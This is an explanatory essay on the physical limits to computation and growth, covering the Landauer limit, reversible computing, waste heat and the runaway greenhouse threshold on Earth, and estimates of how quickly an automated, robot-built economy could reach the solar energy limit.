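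Efficiency on 16-bit numbers has recently improved more slowly than that. The H100 performs 1.4 trillion operations per joule, and a Rubin chip, not counting its server, performs 1.7 to 2.2 trillion, so the gain over roughly four years is at most 60%. Chip makers have gained more from moving to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, but they can't keep shortening numbers for long, because a number needs at least one bit.

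*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that energy per operation has fallen by more than 12 orders of magnitude since ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s. That is at least 40 doublings of efficiency, but CMOS seems to have room for only about eight more.

Going further would need different hardware. The same paper favours neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons by keeping memory next to the processing and sending signals sparingly. Ho and colleagues exclude such chips, analogue circuits and optical wiring from their estimate, so their limit applies to only one family of technology. A more general limit has to come from thermodynamics.

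### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that any computer must give off heat when it erases information, whatever its design. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. This lowers the entropy of the memory by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and they gain it as heat. The least amount of heat is the temperature times the entropy:

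kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J.

(Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves out the factor of 0.693, but the ranges in their model are far wider than the error.) The most that 10 PW could pay for is therefore

10¹⁶ W ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 3.5 × 10³⁶ erasures per second.

A single arithmetic operation erases many bits. An AND gate, for example, is a circuit that outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information about its inputs. A 4-bit multiplier contains 16 AND gates and a dozen small adding circuits, and the processor also overwrites old results. If each of the 30 to 3,000 switches in an operation erases one bit, 10 PW could run about 10³³ to 10³⁵ 4-bit operations per second.

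A bit held by an energy barrier of only kT ln 2 would keep flipping by itself, because the barrier is no larger than the energy of the surrounding atoms' random motion. Ho and colleagues expect a reliable bit to need 10 to 100 times as much energy. The chance of a random flip falls exponentially as the barrier rises, and at 40 times kT it is about 4 in a billion billion for each attempt.

Refrigeration doesn't raise the limit on Earth. An erasure at 30 kelvin would take a tenth as much energy as one at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the other nine tenths to pump the heat back up to 300 kelvin, so the total would be the same.

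No existing chip comes close to this limit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits of this kind as conceptual yardsticks for how efficient a machine could be in absolute terms.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's argument applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. It would need reversible gates, whose outputs always determine their inputs. A controlled-NOT gate, for example, passes one bit through unchanged and flips a second bit only if the first is 1, so applying the gate twice restores both bits.

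Such a machine would soon fill its memory with intermediate results, and clearing them would mean erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way to avoid that erasure. The machine computes its answer, copies it to blank memory and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state. This takes about twice as many steps and requires extra memory for the intermediate results.

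The higher price is speed. An ordinary chip applies the full voltage to a wire at once and loses about ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. A reversible circuit raises the voltage gradually. If it takes a time t, much longer than the circuit's natural response time RC (R is the resistance), the loss falls to about

CV² × RC/t.

Taking ten times as long therefore wastes a tenth as much energy per operation.

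That leads to an awkward exchange rate for a civilisation with a fixed budget. Suppose that N devices each perform f operations per second, and that each operation costs an amount of energy a × f, since faster operations waste more. The total power is P = N × a × f², and the total rate of computation is

N × f = √(N × P ÷ a).

With P held at 10 PW, ten times as much computation requires a hundred times as many devices, each running at a tenth of the speed. The amount of hardware, rather than energy, then becomes the limit, and any task whose steps must run in sequence takes ten times as long.

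The machine also could not keep saving energy by slowing down. Transistors leak a little current all the time, so a slower operation loses more energy to leakage, and beyond some point this loss exceeds what the slowness saves. Random errors also need correcting, which means erasing information about them, and each erased bit dissipates at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. Before building such a machine, engineers would have to redesign CMOS circuits substantially to keep signals on different paths in step. Reversible computing might eventually increase the amount of computation sunlight could run, but nobody can yet say by how much.

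### Must growth stop when the energy supply does?

A civilisation limited to 10 PW might still compute more by doing more operations per joule. The rows below count 4-bit operations, with each pulse across a synapse treated as one operation, and the last column starts from Rubin's peak rate.

| Hardware | Operations per joule | Operations per second on 10 PW | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, peak rate | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 0 |
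| Brain | 3.5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10³¹ | −2 to 8.5 |
| CMOS limit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10³¹ | 8.4 |
| Landauer limit, 30 to 3,000 erasures per operation | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10³³ to 1.2 × 10³⁵ | 13 to 20 |

Real computing sites fall short of the peak rate, so keeping chips busy all the time and using no energy for cooling could add nearly two more doublings of computation.

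How long this would last depends on the pace of growth. At 2.3% a year, or a factor of ten each century, eight doublings would take about 250 years and 20 would take about 600. If computing doubled every year, they would take eight and 20 years.

AI is currently growing faster than that, mostly by using more power. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's count, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the annual gain in hardware efficiency at about 40%. Training computation therefore doubles about 2.3 times a year, and efficiency accounts for about 0.5 of those doublings. Longer training runs account for some of the rest, but most of the growth would have stopped if the power supply had stopped growing.

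Greater efficiency has not reduced total energy use either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that cost about a tenth as much to run as its rivals, people found so many new uses for cheap tokens that total consumption rose, according to *Photons = Tokens*. So while more energy is still available, gains in efficiency may cause a civilisation to reach the limit sooner. Once the supply is fixed, they can only increase the amount of computation it runs.

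Operations per joule may also understate the gains that matter to users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. NVIDIA claims that Rubin produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation on one particular model. Better software also helps. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task falls at least tenfold a year, a figure that includes all these effects.

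Many economists would argue that an economy could keep growing on a fixed energy supply for as long as people, or machines, kept having better ideas. An economy grows when it produces more value, and no law of physics sets how much value a joule can produce. The same amount of computation can produce a useless drug design or a cure. World energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025 while the world economy grew by roughly 3%, so people already get slightly more value from each joule every year.

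Tom Murphy, a physicist who taught at the University of California, San Diego, disputes this. He made his case in a 2012 essay on his blog, *Do the Math*, written as a dinner conversation with an economist, and later in the journal *Nature Physics*. He argues that energy use cannot grow forever on a finite planet. If the economy kept growing after energy use levelled off, energy would make up a shrinking share of it. If people spend 10% of their income on energy today, and the economy grows 2.3% a year while the supply and price of energy stay fixed, that share would fall to 1% after a century and 0.1% after two. Eventually one rich buyer could afford all the energy in the world. Murphy finds that absurd, because everyone needs energy to eat, keep warm and make things, and its owners would never sell it so cheaply. He concludes that energy's share of the economy cannot fall below some minimum,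 so economic growth must end not long after energy use stops growing.

The share of spending that goes to an essential good can fall, as it has for food. Farming once made up most of the economy and is now about 4% of it worldwide. But this happened because farmers grew much more food, and a civilisation at its solar limit could not produce more energy.

Murphy's floor is more believable for an economy of machines than for today's. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years about $3,000. If automated factories made chips very cheaply, electricity would become the main expense. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the CMOS limit, the electricity for Astra's 10²⁷ operations would cost about $100,000, compared with the $500 million to $1 billion that Infobae gives for the actual run. Cheaper hardware could bring the cost of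 such a run much closer to $100,000, but it could not fall below that unless electricity got cheaper. With a fixed supply and growing demand, electricity would get more expensive.

A floor under energy's share doesn't by itself stop growth, however. The price of a joule can rise along with the value that people get from it, and then the share stays constant while the economy grows. The land in the middle of a large city has behaved in this way. Its area is fixed, but the city's economy can keep growing, and the land becomes more expensive. Murphy's conclusion needs a further premise, that the value people can get from a joule has a maximum. If energy is essential, then

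output ≤ energy supply × greatest value per joule,

and with the first factor fixed, growth lasts exactly as long as the second can rise.

For computing, value per joule is the number of operations per joule times the value of each operation. The table gives an upper limit on operations per joule, at least for machines that erase information. The value of each operation has no known limit, but it has tended to fall as operations became plentiful. Shulman estimates that each doubling of computation has brought about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue. At that ratio, the eight doublings left in CMOS would bring fewer than two doublings of revenue.

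Shulman expects the ratio to rise to one or more as machines become able to do every kind of work. But that includes building, farming and transport, where efficiency has much less room to improve. Good electric motors already turn more than 90% of their energy into motion, so their efficiency can rise by less than a sixth of a doubling. Murphy's argument is strongest for this kind of work. If demand were for ever more physical goods, the economy would stall soon after its energy supply stopped growing.

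An economy devoted mainly to better knowledge, designs and entertainment could grow for much longer, though probably not forever. At 2.3% a year, it would have to produce ten billion times as much value after a thousand years, on the same 10 PW. Reaching the Landauer limit would contribute a factor of at most about a million. Better ideas would have to contribute the remaining factor of ten thousand, and the whole ten billion over the following thousand years.

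## Would the planet overheat before its sunlight was used up?

A civilisation that ran its machines on 10 PW would have to get rid of 10 PW of heat. Chips turn their electricity into heat almost at once. Motors and factories do the same a little later, apart from the small share of energy that is stored in materials such as steel. Earth can shed this heat only by radiating it to space, and it has to be warmer to radiate more. How much warmer depends on where the energy came from.

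### Why the source of the energy matters

Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels add to the heat the Sun supplies, because they release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei or underground. Fusion plants, if engineers can build them, would also add heat by releasing energy from hydrogen. Power beamed down from collectors in space adds heat too, because the light the collectors catch would otherwise have missed the planet.

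Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth becomes heat whether or not machines use it. Bare ground absorbs it and warms up. A solar panel turns about a fifth of it into electricity, which becomes heat in a data centre or a factory. This adds to the planet's total heat only if the panel absorbs light that the surface underneath used to reflect. Wind turbines and dams add no heat, since friction would have turned the same motion into heat.

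Zhu and Zhu (2026) rely on this distinction in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* when they call solar and wind power for computing "thermodynamically safe". That is nearly right for the amounts people use now, but at petawatt scale the colour of the solar panels matters a great deal.

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) traces the worry about overheating to the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who pointed out in 1969 that the energy people use turns into heat, most of which adds to the heat from the Sun. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner argued in 1975 that this heat would limit the growth of any civilisation on its own planet. In 2008 the American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimated that if the use of non-solar energy grew by 2% a year, the resulting heat would warm Earth by 3 °C in a little under 300 years.

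Waste heat currently has a tiny effect on the planet's temperature. The 20 TW that people use comes to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The brief for policy makers from IGCC, a project that updates the main climate indicators every year, puts the total human influence on the planet's energy balance at about 3.10 watts per square metre in 2025, nearly 80 times as much. Greenhouse gases, rather than the heat of engines and power stations, therefore cause almost all of today's warming, which *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts at 1.37 °C. Carbon dioxide also goes on trapping heat for centuries after the fuel is burned, whereas machines stop giving off waste heat once they are switched off.

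### The energy-balance model

Balbi and Lingam wanted to know how hot a planet would become if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing. Their model sets the heat that leaves each square metre equal to the heat that arrives. In simplified notation,

εσT⁴ = S(1 − A)/4 + P/(4πR²).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Earth |
|---|---|---|
| T | Average surface temperature | 288 K |
| σ | Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates | 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴ |
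| ε | Share of the surface's radiation that gets past greenhouse gases and cloud | about 0.61 |
| S | Strength of sunlight above the atmosphere | 1,361 W/m² |
| A | Albedo | about 0.3 |
| P | Heat from sources other than sunlight | about 0.02 PW |
| R | Earth's radius | 6.371 × 10⁶ m |

Without P, the equation describes the natural balance, in which Earth absorbs and radiates about 120 PW. If ε and A stay fixed as the planet warms, the temperature with added heat is

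T = 288 K × (1 + P/120 PW)^¼.

The fourth root makes the planet look quite tolerant, because it takes 4% more heat to raise the temperature by 1%. For 1 PW,

288 K × (1 + 1/120)^¼ ≈ 288.6 K,

a warming of 0.6 K. (A difference of one kelvin is the same as a difference of one degree Celsius.) Adding 10 PW gives 294 K, or 6 K of warming, and adding 90 PW gives 331 K, or 43 K.

### What feedbacks do to these numbers

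Warming changes both ε and A. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, so a smaller share of the surface's radiation escapes. Snow and ice melt and expose darker ground and sea. Clouds also change, and on balance those changes add to the warming.

Climate scientists combine these effects in one number, the extra heat that Earth sheds for each degree of warming. With ε and A fixed it would be about 3.3 watts per square metre. Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, put the real value at 1.16, with a very likely range of 0.51 to 1.81. Each watt of added heat therefore warms the planet almost three times as much as the simple model suggests. One petawatt is 1.96 watts per square metre, so

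1.96 W/m² ÷ 1.16 W/m² per K ≈ 1.7 K,

or anywhere from 1.1 to 3.8 K over the whole range.

The warming caused by carbon dioxide provides a check on this figure. Doubling the gas's concentration has the same effect on the energy balance as adding 3.93 watts per square metre, or 2 PW over the whole Earth. The chapter's best estimate of the eventual warming is 3 °C, or 1.5 °C per petawatt. Both figures describe the warming after the oceans have caught up, which takes centuries, so a fast-growing civilisation could overshoot a safe level long before it felt the full effect.

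| Added heat | Per m² of Earth's surface | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 PW (today's energy use) | 0.04 W | 0.01 K | 0.03 K |
| 1 PW | 2 W | 0.6 K | 1.7 K |
| 10 PW | 20 W | 6 K | 17 K or more |
| 90 PW | 176 W | 43 K | no stable temperature |

A warming of 2 K thus takes a little over 1 PW, about 60 times present energy use and less than 1% of the sunlight Earth intercepts. If the 2 K has to include the 1.37 °C of warming people have already caused, only about 0.4 PW remains.

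The 17 K figure for 10 PW is much less reliable than the figure for 1 PW. It assumes that the feedbacks stay as strong as they are now, but the chapter concludes that the planet sheds less extra heat per degree as it gets hotter. Beyond some point, further warming does not increase the heat it sheds.

### The most heat a wet planet can radiate

Water vapour limits how much heat a planet can radiate to space. Once the air holds enough vapour to block infrared light at every wavelength, only the upper atmosphere radiates to space, and its output no longer depends on how hot the surface is. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, put the limit at about 282 watts per square metre for air saturated with vapour. A planet that absorbs more than it can emit keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated and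 its surface is hot enough to glow. Astronomers call this a runaway greenhouse.

Heat has the same effect on the atmosphere whether it comes from above or below. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) applies the same limit, which it puts at 280 to 310 watts per square metre, to planets whose interiors are hot because a nearby star's gravity keeps flexing them. It adds this internal heat to the absorbed starlight, so a planet that would be safe on its starlight alone can cross the limit. Waste heat from machines would add to the total in the same way.

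This makes waste heat dangerous in a way that carbon dioxide is not. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that more carbon dioxide warms the surface without changing how much the planet emits. They therefore think greenhouse gas emissions are unlikely to cause a runaway, though they don't rule out an abrupt change to a hot, wet climate that would be nearly as bad. Waste heat, however, adds to what the planet has to emit. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre, and adding 90 PW would raise the total to about 416. That is far above any estimate of the maximum, so the simple model's 43 K of warming describes a climate that could not exist.

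The gap between 240 and 282 watts per square metre comes to about 21 PW, but much less added heat might be enough to start a runaway, because a warming planet also absorbs more sunlight. Leconte and colleagues estimated the threshold by increasing the sunlight step by step in a three-dimensional global climate model. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere now averages 341 watts per square metre, and above about 375 the model never settled at a stable temperature. Clouds rose higher and trapped more heat than they reflected, which made the climate less stable, but dry air over the subtropics had a larger stabilising effect because it let out more heat than saturated air can. Before the runaway began, parts of the continents could reach about 100 °C.

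Earth absorbs about 70% of its sunlight now and might absorb 80% in a much hotter climate, so the extra 34 watts per square metre of sunlight would heat the planet as much as 24 to 27 watts per square metre of waste heat, or 12 to 14 PW in total. Kopparapu, Ramirez and colleagues (2013), in *Habitable Zones Around Main-Sequence Stars*, used a simpler model without clouds and found that 6% more sunlight would start a runaway, which gives a threshold of 7 to 8 PW by the same conversion. They warn that their model exaggerates the danger because it assumes air saturated with water vapour everywhere. Still, 10 PW of waste heat from fusion plants falls between the two thresholds.

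Neither threshold is a good guide to how much warming living things could tolerate. Balbi and Lingam use two limits, about 6 K of warming for serious damage to the biosphere and about 42 K for the eventual loss of liquid water. In the model without feedbacks, the planet reaches these limits at roughly 10 and 87 PW. With feedbacks, only about 3.5 PW would cause 6 K of warming, and the oceans would be lost well before 87 PW. Kopparapu and colleagues say that a rise of 5 to 10 degrees could be devastating for people.

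Computer chips work at temperatures that would kill a person, although cooling them gets harder as the air warms. So a machine civilisation indifferent to living things might accept several petawatts of added heat. It would still have reason to avoid a runaway greenhouse effect, which would leave the surface hot enough to melt most metals.

### How long growth could continue

Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet whose energy use grew by 1% a year would stop being habitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself. For added heat on Earth, this is easy to check. Growth at a rate g takes a time

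t = ln(P/P₀)/g

to get from P₀ to P. Starting from 20 TW and growing at 1% a year, energy use would reach 1 PW after about 390 years, the 10 PW for their lower threshold after 620 and the 87 PW for the upper one after 840. At the 1.7% by which world energy supply grew in 2025, the first petawatt would take about 230 years.

Zhu and Zhu expect the limit much sooner. They argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will be the main bottleneck for AI within decades, and that Earth already sheds heat at close to its maximum rate. They give no figure for the limit. On the numbers above, Earth emits about 240 of a possible 282 watts per square metre, including 0.04 watts of waste heat. Data centres used 55 GW in 2025 and would need a little over 60 years to reach 1 PW at that year's growth rate of 17%. "Decades" is therefore possible, but only if growth continued at that rate for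 longer than the AI industry has existed.

They also hope that AI could offset its own heat by making the rest of the economy less wasteful. A computer that plots better routes for cargo ships, for example, might save far more energy in fuel than it uses. But such savings can't exceed the 20 TW that people use today, which is 2% of a petawatt.

Balbi and Lingam's timescale for solar power is less reliable than their timescale for added heat. They assume that a planet completely covered in collectors would have an albedo of zero. Earth would then absorb the 51 PW of sunlight it now reflects, and the simple model gives a warming of 27 K. But clouds and air reflect about three-quarters of that light, and panels on the ground would not stop them. Even perfectly black panels everywhere would add only the 12 PW that land and sea now reflect, which gives a warming of 7 K without feedbacks.

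The paper's maximum Kardashev level, 0.85 to 0.9, also needs care. It depends on the habitable zone, the range of starlight in which a planet can keep liquid water. Kopparapu and colleagues give the limits of the zone as multiples of the 1,360 watts per square metre that Earth receives, 0.343 and 1.015 on cautious assumptions and 0.32 and 1.76 on generous ones. The difference between the limits, multiplied by the planet's surface area, should give the most power that a civilisation could release. Using the multiples as they stand gives

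(1.015 − 0.343) × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴,

which is a Kardashev level of 0.85, and the generous limits give 0.89. These match the paper, but the multiples are pure numbers. In watts per square metre the result is 1,360 times greater, about 5 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ watts, and the level rises to between 1.17 and 1.20.

So the published figure seems to lack a factor of 1,360, and anyone who wants to use it should first check the equation in the journal. At 1% growth, that factor would add about 720 years to the time needed to reach the maximum, making it about 1,350 years instead of under 1,000. The calculation also multiplies starlight by the planet's whole surface area instead of the area of its disc, and correcting this lowers the level to about 1.1. None of this helps Earth very much, because the calculation is for a planet that starts at the cold edge of the zone and can warm across its full width,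 while Earth is already near the hot edge.

### The colour of the ground

How much heat real panels would add depends mainly on what they cover. For each joule of electricity, the added heat is

(albedo of the surface − albedo of the panel) ÷ efficiency of the panel.

The strength of the sunlight cancels out. The rows for panels below assume that they are 22% efficient and reflect 5% of the light. These rows slightly overstate the heat, because some of the light the ground reflects never escapes the atmosphere.

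| Source of electricity | Heat added per joule | Electricity for 1 PW of added heat |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 3 J | 0.33 PW |
| Power beamed from space | at least 1 J | at most 1 PW |
| Panels on pale desert (albedo 0.35) | 1.4 J | 0.7 PW |
| Panels on average land (0.25) | 0.9 J | 1.1 PW |
| Panels on open sea (0.07) | 0.09 J | 11 PW |

Deserts, the usual choice for giant solar farms because they are sunny and almost empty, are among the worst places for the planet's heat balance because they are pale. When a panel that reflects 5% of sunlight covers sand that reflects 35%, the extra sunlight absorbed exceeds the electricity the panel makes. On snow with an albedo of 0.8, a panel would add 3.4 joules of heat per joule of electricity, more than a nuclear reactor does.

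The heat added by solar panels hardly matters at today's scale, because they produce only 0.32 TW and replace fuels whose carbon dioxide does far more harm. A civilisation that covered all the land with panels would generate 6 PW of electricity but also add about 5.5 PW of heat, enough for 9 K of warming after feedbacks. On land, the heat would become intolerable for people when panels covered around a fifth of the surface, with most of the sunlight still unused.

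The sea is already nearly as dark as a panel, so covering the whole ocean with panels would add only 1.3 PW of heat while delivering about 15 PW. But this energy balance leaves out that the panels would stop most of the evaporation that feeds clouds and rain. If clouds and air reflected even a tenth less light, another 4 PW would get in, three times the heat the panels add. This model is too simple to show whether the climate would get warmer or colder overall.

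More efficient panels would add less heat per joule of electricity everywhere, because they make more electricity from the same absorbed light. At 39% efficiency, the record for laboratory cells in unconcentrated sunlight, a panel on average land would add half a joule of heat per joule of electricity.

Shulman describes his budget of 5 to 10% of the sunlight as close to the energy use that Earth could sustain. The published summary of *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, podcast host Rob Wiblin's interview with him, calls waste heat the toughest of Earth's physical limits to engineer around. Harvesting 5%, or 8.7 PW, from panels at sea would add about 0.8 PW of heat and warm the planet by 1.3 K if the clouds stayed as they are. Fusion plants supplying the same 8.7 PW would add at least ten times as much heat and could start runaway warming. His budget is therefore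 plausible for solar power at sea but far too high for anything that brings new heat to the surface.

### Could nuclear power get past the solar limit?

Fusion would remove any shortage of energy. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply 10 PW for roughly 50 million years. A civilisation with working fusion plants would not need sunlight or have to cover half the planet in panels, and it could build the plants anywhere.

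Heat would limit nuclear power long before it could supply as much electricity as solar panels could. A present-day nuclear power station adds three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, two at the plant and one where the electricity is used. If the planet can take 1 PW of added heat, such stations could provide 0.33 PW of electricity. Even a plant that wasted nothing would add one joule of heat for each joule it delivered, so nuclear power could supply at most 1 PW within that limit. That is a sixth of what commercial solar panels on all the land could make, and a fifteenth of what they could make at sea.

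Nuclear power is a reasonable choice for a much smaller economy. Supplying all of today's electricity from fission would release about 11 TW of heat and warm the planet by roughly 0.02 K, far less than generating the same electricity from coal would. Waste heat becomes an objection to nuclear power only when energy use has grown at least tenfold.

### Ways to get rid of the heat

Economists have begun to include waste heat in their models. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* (2025) adapts models of the damage from carbon emissions so that waste heat reduces production. It finds that growth can continue indefinitely only if people address the heat. On Earth, they could choose darker sites for solar panels, let more heat escape, or let less sunlight in.

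A solar farm in a desert could offset its own heat with white surfaces. Raising the albedo of sand from 0.35 to 0.8 reflects an extra 45% of the sunlight, so two-thirds of a square metre of white ground would cancel the heat from each square metre of panel. Other heat sources would require very large areas. Offsetting 1 PW from reactors, for example, would mean making 11 million square kilometres of land, slightly more than the area of Europe, much more reflective and keeping it clean.

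Removing carbon dioxide from the air would let more heat escape. Reversing the entire human influence on the climate, about 3.1 watts per square metre, would offset 1.6 PW of waste heat. Removing more carbon dioxide would soon harm plants, which need it to grow.

Balbi and Lingam also list fine particles in the upper atmosphere and shades in space as ways to reflect sunlight before it reaches the ground. Particles in the air, mostly from burning fuel, already offset about 1.1 watts per square metre, according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, equivalent to 0.6 PW of waste heat. They don't stay up for long, however, and the IGCC brief attributes most of the faster warming since the early 2000s to cleaner air. A civilisation that relied on particles to offset 10 PW would have to replace them constantly, and if it stopped while its machines kept running, the planet would start to heat up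 within a few years.

A shade in space would last longer. Earth already reflects 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, so a shade has to block 1.4 PW for each petawatt of heat it offsets. Offsetting 1 PW would take at least a million square kilometres of material, about the area of Egypt, between Earth and the Sun. Goldblatt and Watson conclude that only methods that reduce the sunlight Earth absorbs would help against a runaway greenhouse.

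Sunshades and fusion together could in principle let a civilisation use more power than solar panels on Earth can deliver. Offsetting the heat from 10 PW of fusion would require blocking 14 PW of sunlight, or 8% of the supply. At 120 PW, the shades would have to block all the sunlight, and heat from the power plants alone would keep the surface at 288 K. Plants would lose the light they need long before that point. Releasing more than 120 PW while keeping the climate steady would require a weaker greenhouse effect or machines that released their heat away from Earth.

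## How quickly could an automated economy reach the limit?

Heat, land and sunlight would limit a civilisation only after its energy use had grown several hundredfold. How soon that happened would depend mainly on the rate of growth. The exact position of the limit matters much less, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. The number of doublings is

log₂(limit ÷ starting point).

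Commercial solar panels on all the world's land could deliver 6 PW, 300 times the 20 TW people use today. Reaching 6 PW from 20 TW would take 8.2 doublings, and covering the oceans as well would add only about two more. But most of the 20 TW comes from fossil fuels. Starting from the 0.32 TW that solar panels generate, reaching 6 PW would take 14.2 doublings.

| Growth | Doubling time | From 20 TW to 6 PW | From 0.32 TW to 6 PW |
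|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 290 years | 500 years |
| 30% a year | 2.6 years | 22 years | 38 years |
| 62% a year | 1.4 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| Fastest solar build-out | 16 days | 4 months | 7 to 8 months |

The first row is close to the present growth rate of world energy supply, and the second matches the growth of solar output in 2025. If solar output kept growing at that rate, panels would fill the land in the early 2060s even without robots, but growth in young industries usually slows as they get bigger. The last two rows come from estimates of how fast an automated economy could expand.

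The true starting point lies somewhere between the two columns, because an economy can use its existing energy to build panels. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. A tenth of the world's energy supply could therefore build enough panels each year to add very roughly 2 TW of solar output, six times what all panels deliver now.

Growth of this kind also ends abruptly. If they doubled every 1.4 years, panels would spread from a tenth of the land to all of it in under five years. Their heat would become intolerable for people when the panels covered around a fifth of the land, a little over three years before they covered all of it.

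### An economy that builds its own workers

Economists call growth explosive when it is about ten times as fast as today's. Growth has sped up before, because larger populations had more ideas and better ideas fed larger populations. That feedback weakened once families grew richer and had fewer children. Machines that could do people's work might restore it, since factories with enough materials and energy could keep making more of them. The economists Trammell and Korinek take seriously the possibility of a change as profound as the Industrial Revolution. An industrial explosion is the physical part of such a change, in which machines build more machines without human labour.

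Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has made the most detailed estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow. He uses input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

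Every industry's output goes to one of a few uses. Other industries consume some of it as parts and materials, some replaces worn-out equipment, and some becomes new equipment. People consume the rest. If people consumed nothing and the economy reinvested everything, its fastest steady growth rate would be the largest g that satisfies

x = (A + D + gK)x,

where x is the list of all the industries' outputs. A, D and K are tables of the materials, repairs and equipment that each industry needs per unit of output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find g.

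With a single industry this becomes g = (1 − a − d)/k. Suppose a factory with $1 million of machines makes $1 million of machines a year, of which $400,000 are used up as parts and $100,000 replace worn-out machines, so a = 0.4, d = 0.1 and k = 1. The remaining $500,000 of machines expand the factory, so g is 0.5 a year and the factory doubles in size in ln 2 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.4 years.

In the article series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) does this calculation for 398 American industries. He assumes that robots and computers can do all the work but that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. The rates below leave out construction delays.

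| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace workers, factories keep present hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Factories also run at the pace of a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Industry also drops offices and other things only people need | 1.15 | 7 months |
| All energy also comes from solar electricity | 0.48 | 17 months |

Labour in these calculations is cheap but not free. A robot body that costs $30,000 and works around the clock at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The computing that controls it runs in a data centre and is assumed to take 10¹⁵ operations per second to match one person's thinking. That is a tenth of Sharma's central estimate for the human brain, but the result hardly depends on this figure. When Binder makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the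 economy still doubles in just over two years at present hours.

The result also does not depend much on American data. The same method, applied to coarser tables and assuming labour is free, gives doubling times ranging from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 years for Germany.

Other assumptions matter more. Binder starts from the 0.79 rate and allows for costlier mining and delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which raises the doubling time to 1.2 years. If people also consumed part of the output, as a standard model of saving predicts, the doubling time would be about 2.2 years.

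Better-chosen production methods would speed up growth again. Modern factories use a lot of machinery to save on workers, which makes no sense once robots are cheap. In many industries, the methods of 1947, which used more labour and less equipment, would let the economy grow faster. Durable machines would also be a poor investment, because an economy that doubled every year would be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wore out. Binder reaches growth rates of 1 to 2 a year, or doublings every four to eight months, by choosing the fastest methods from five sets of tables between 1947 and 2017 and making equipment cheaper and shorter-lived.

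### Why the first doubling takes longest

The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow like this immediately. It would first have to expand the industries that supply all the others. Binder models this transition for the United States, requiring that people never consume less than they do today.

Machinery and metal production double within months. Energy production takes longest to double, because it is already a large industry and each new power station needs a lot of equipment. If the country reinvested half its output and new equipment took half a year to enter service, energy output would double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later.

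If the remaining six doublings took 1.4 years each, growing from 20 TW to 6 PW would take nearly 16 years instead of 12. This estimate is still optimistic, because it assumes that the whole world could expand as fast as the United States and that all factories would run around the clock.

### Why solar power slows the economy down

Fossil fuels could not power the expansion for long. Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that building five times today's stock of factories and equipment would take more oil than remains. Coal would last, but burning it on that scale would wreck the climate.

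Switching to solar power more than halves the growth rate, from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, because solar panels take so long to repay the energy that went into them. If a panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ, millions of joules) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, its energy payback time T is ten days. Even if it put all its output into making more panels, the growth rate could not exceed

g = 1/T,

or 0.1 a day, which means a doubling every seven days.

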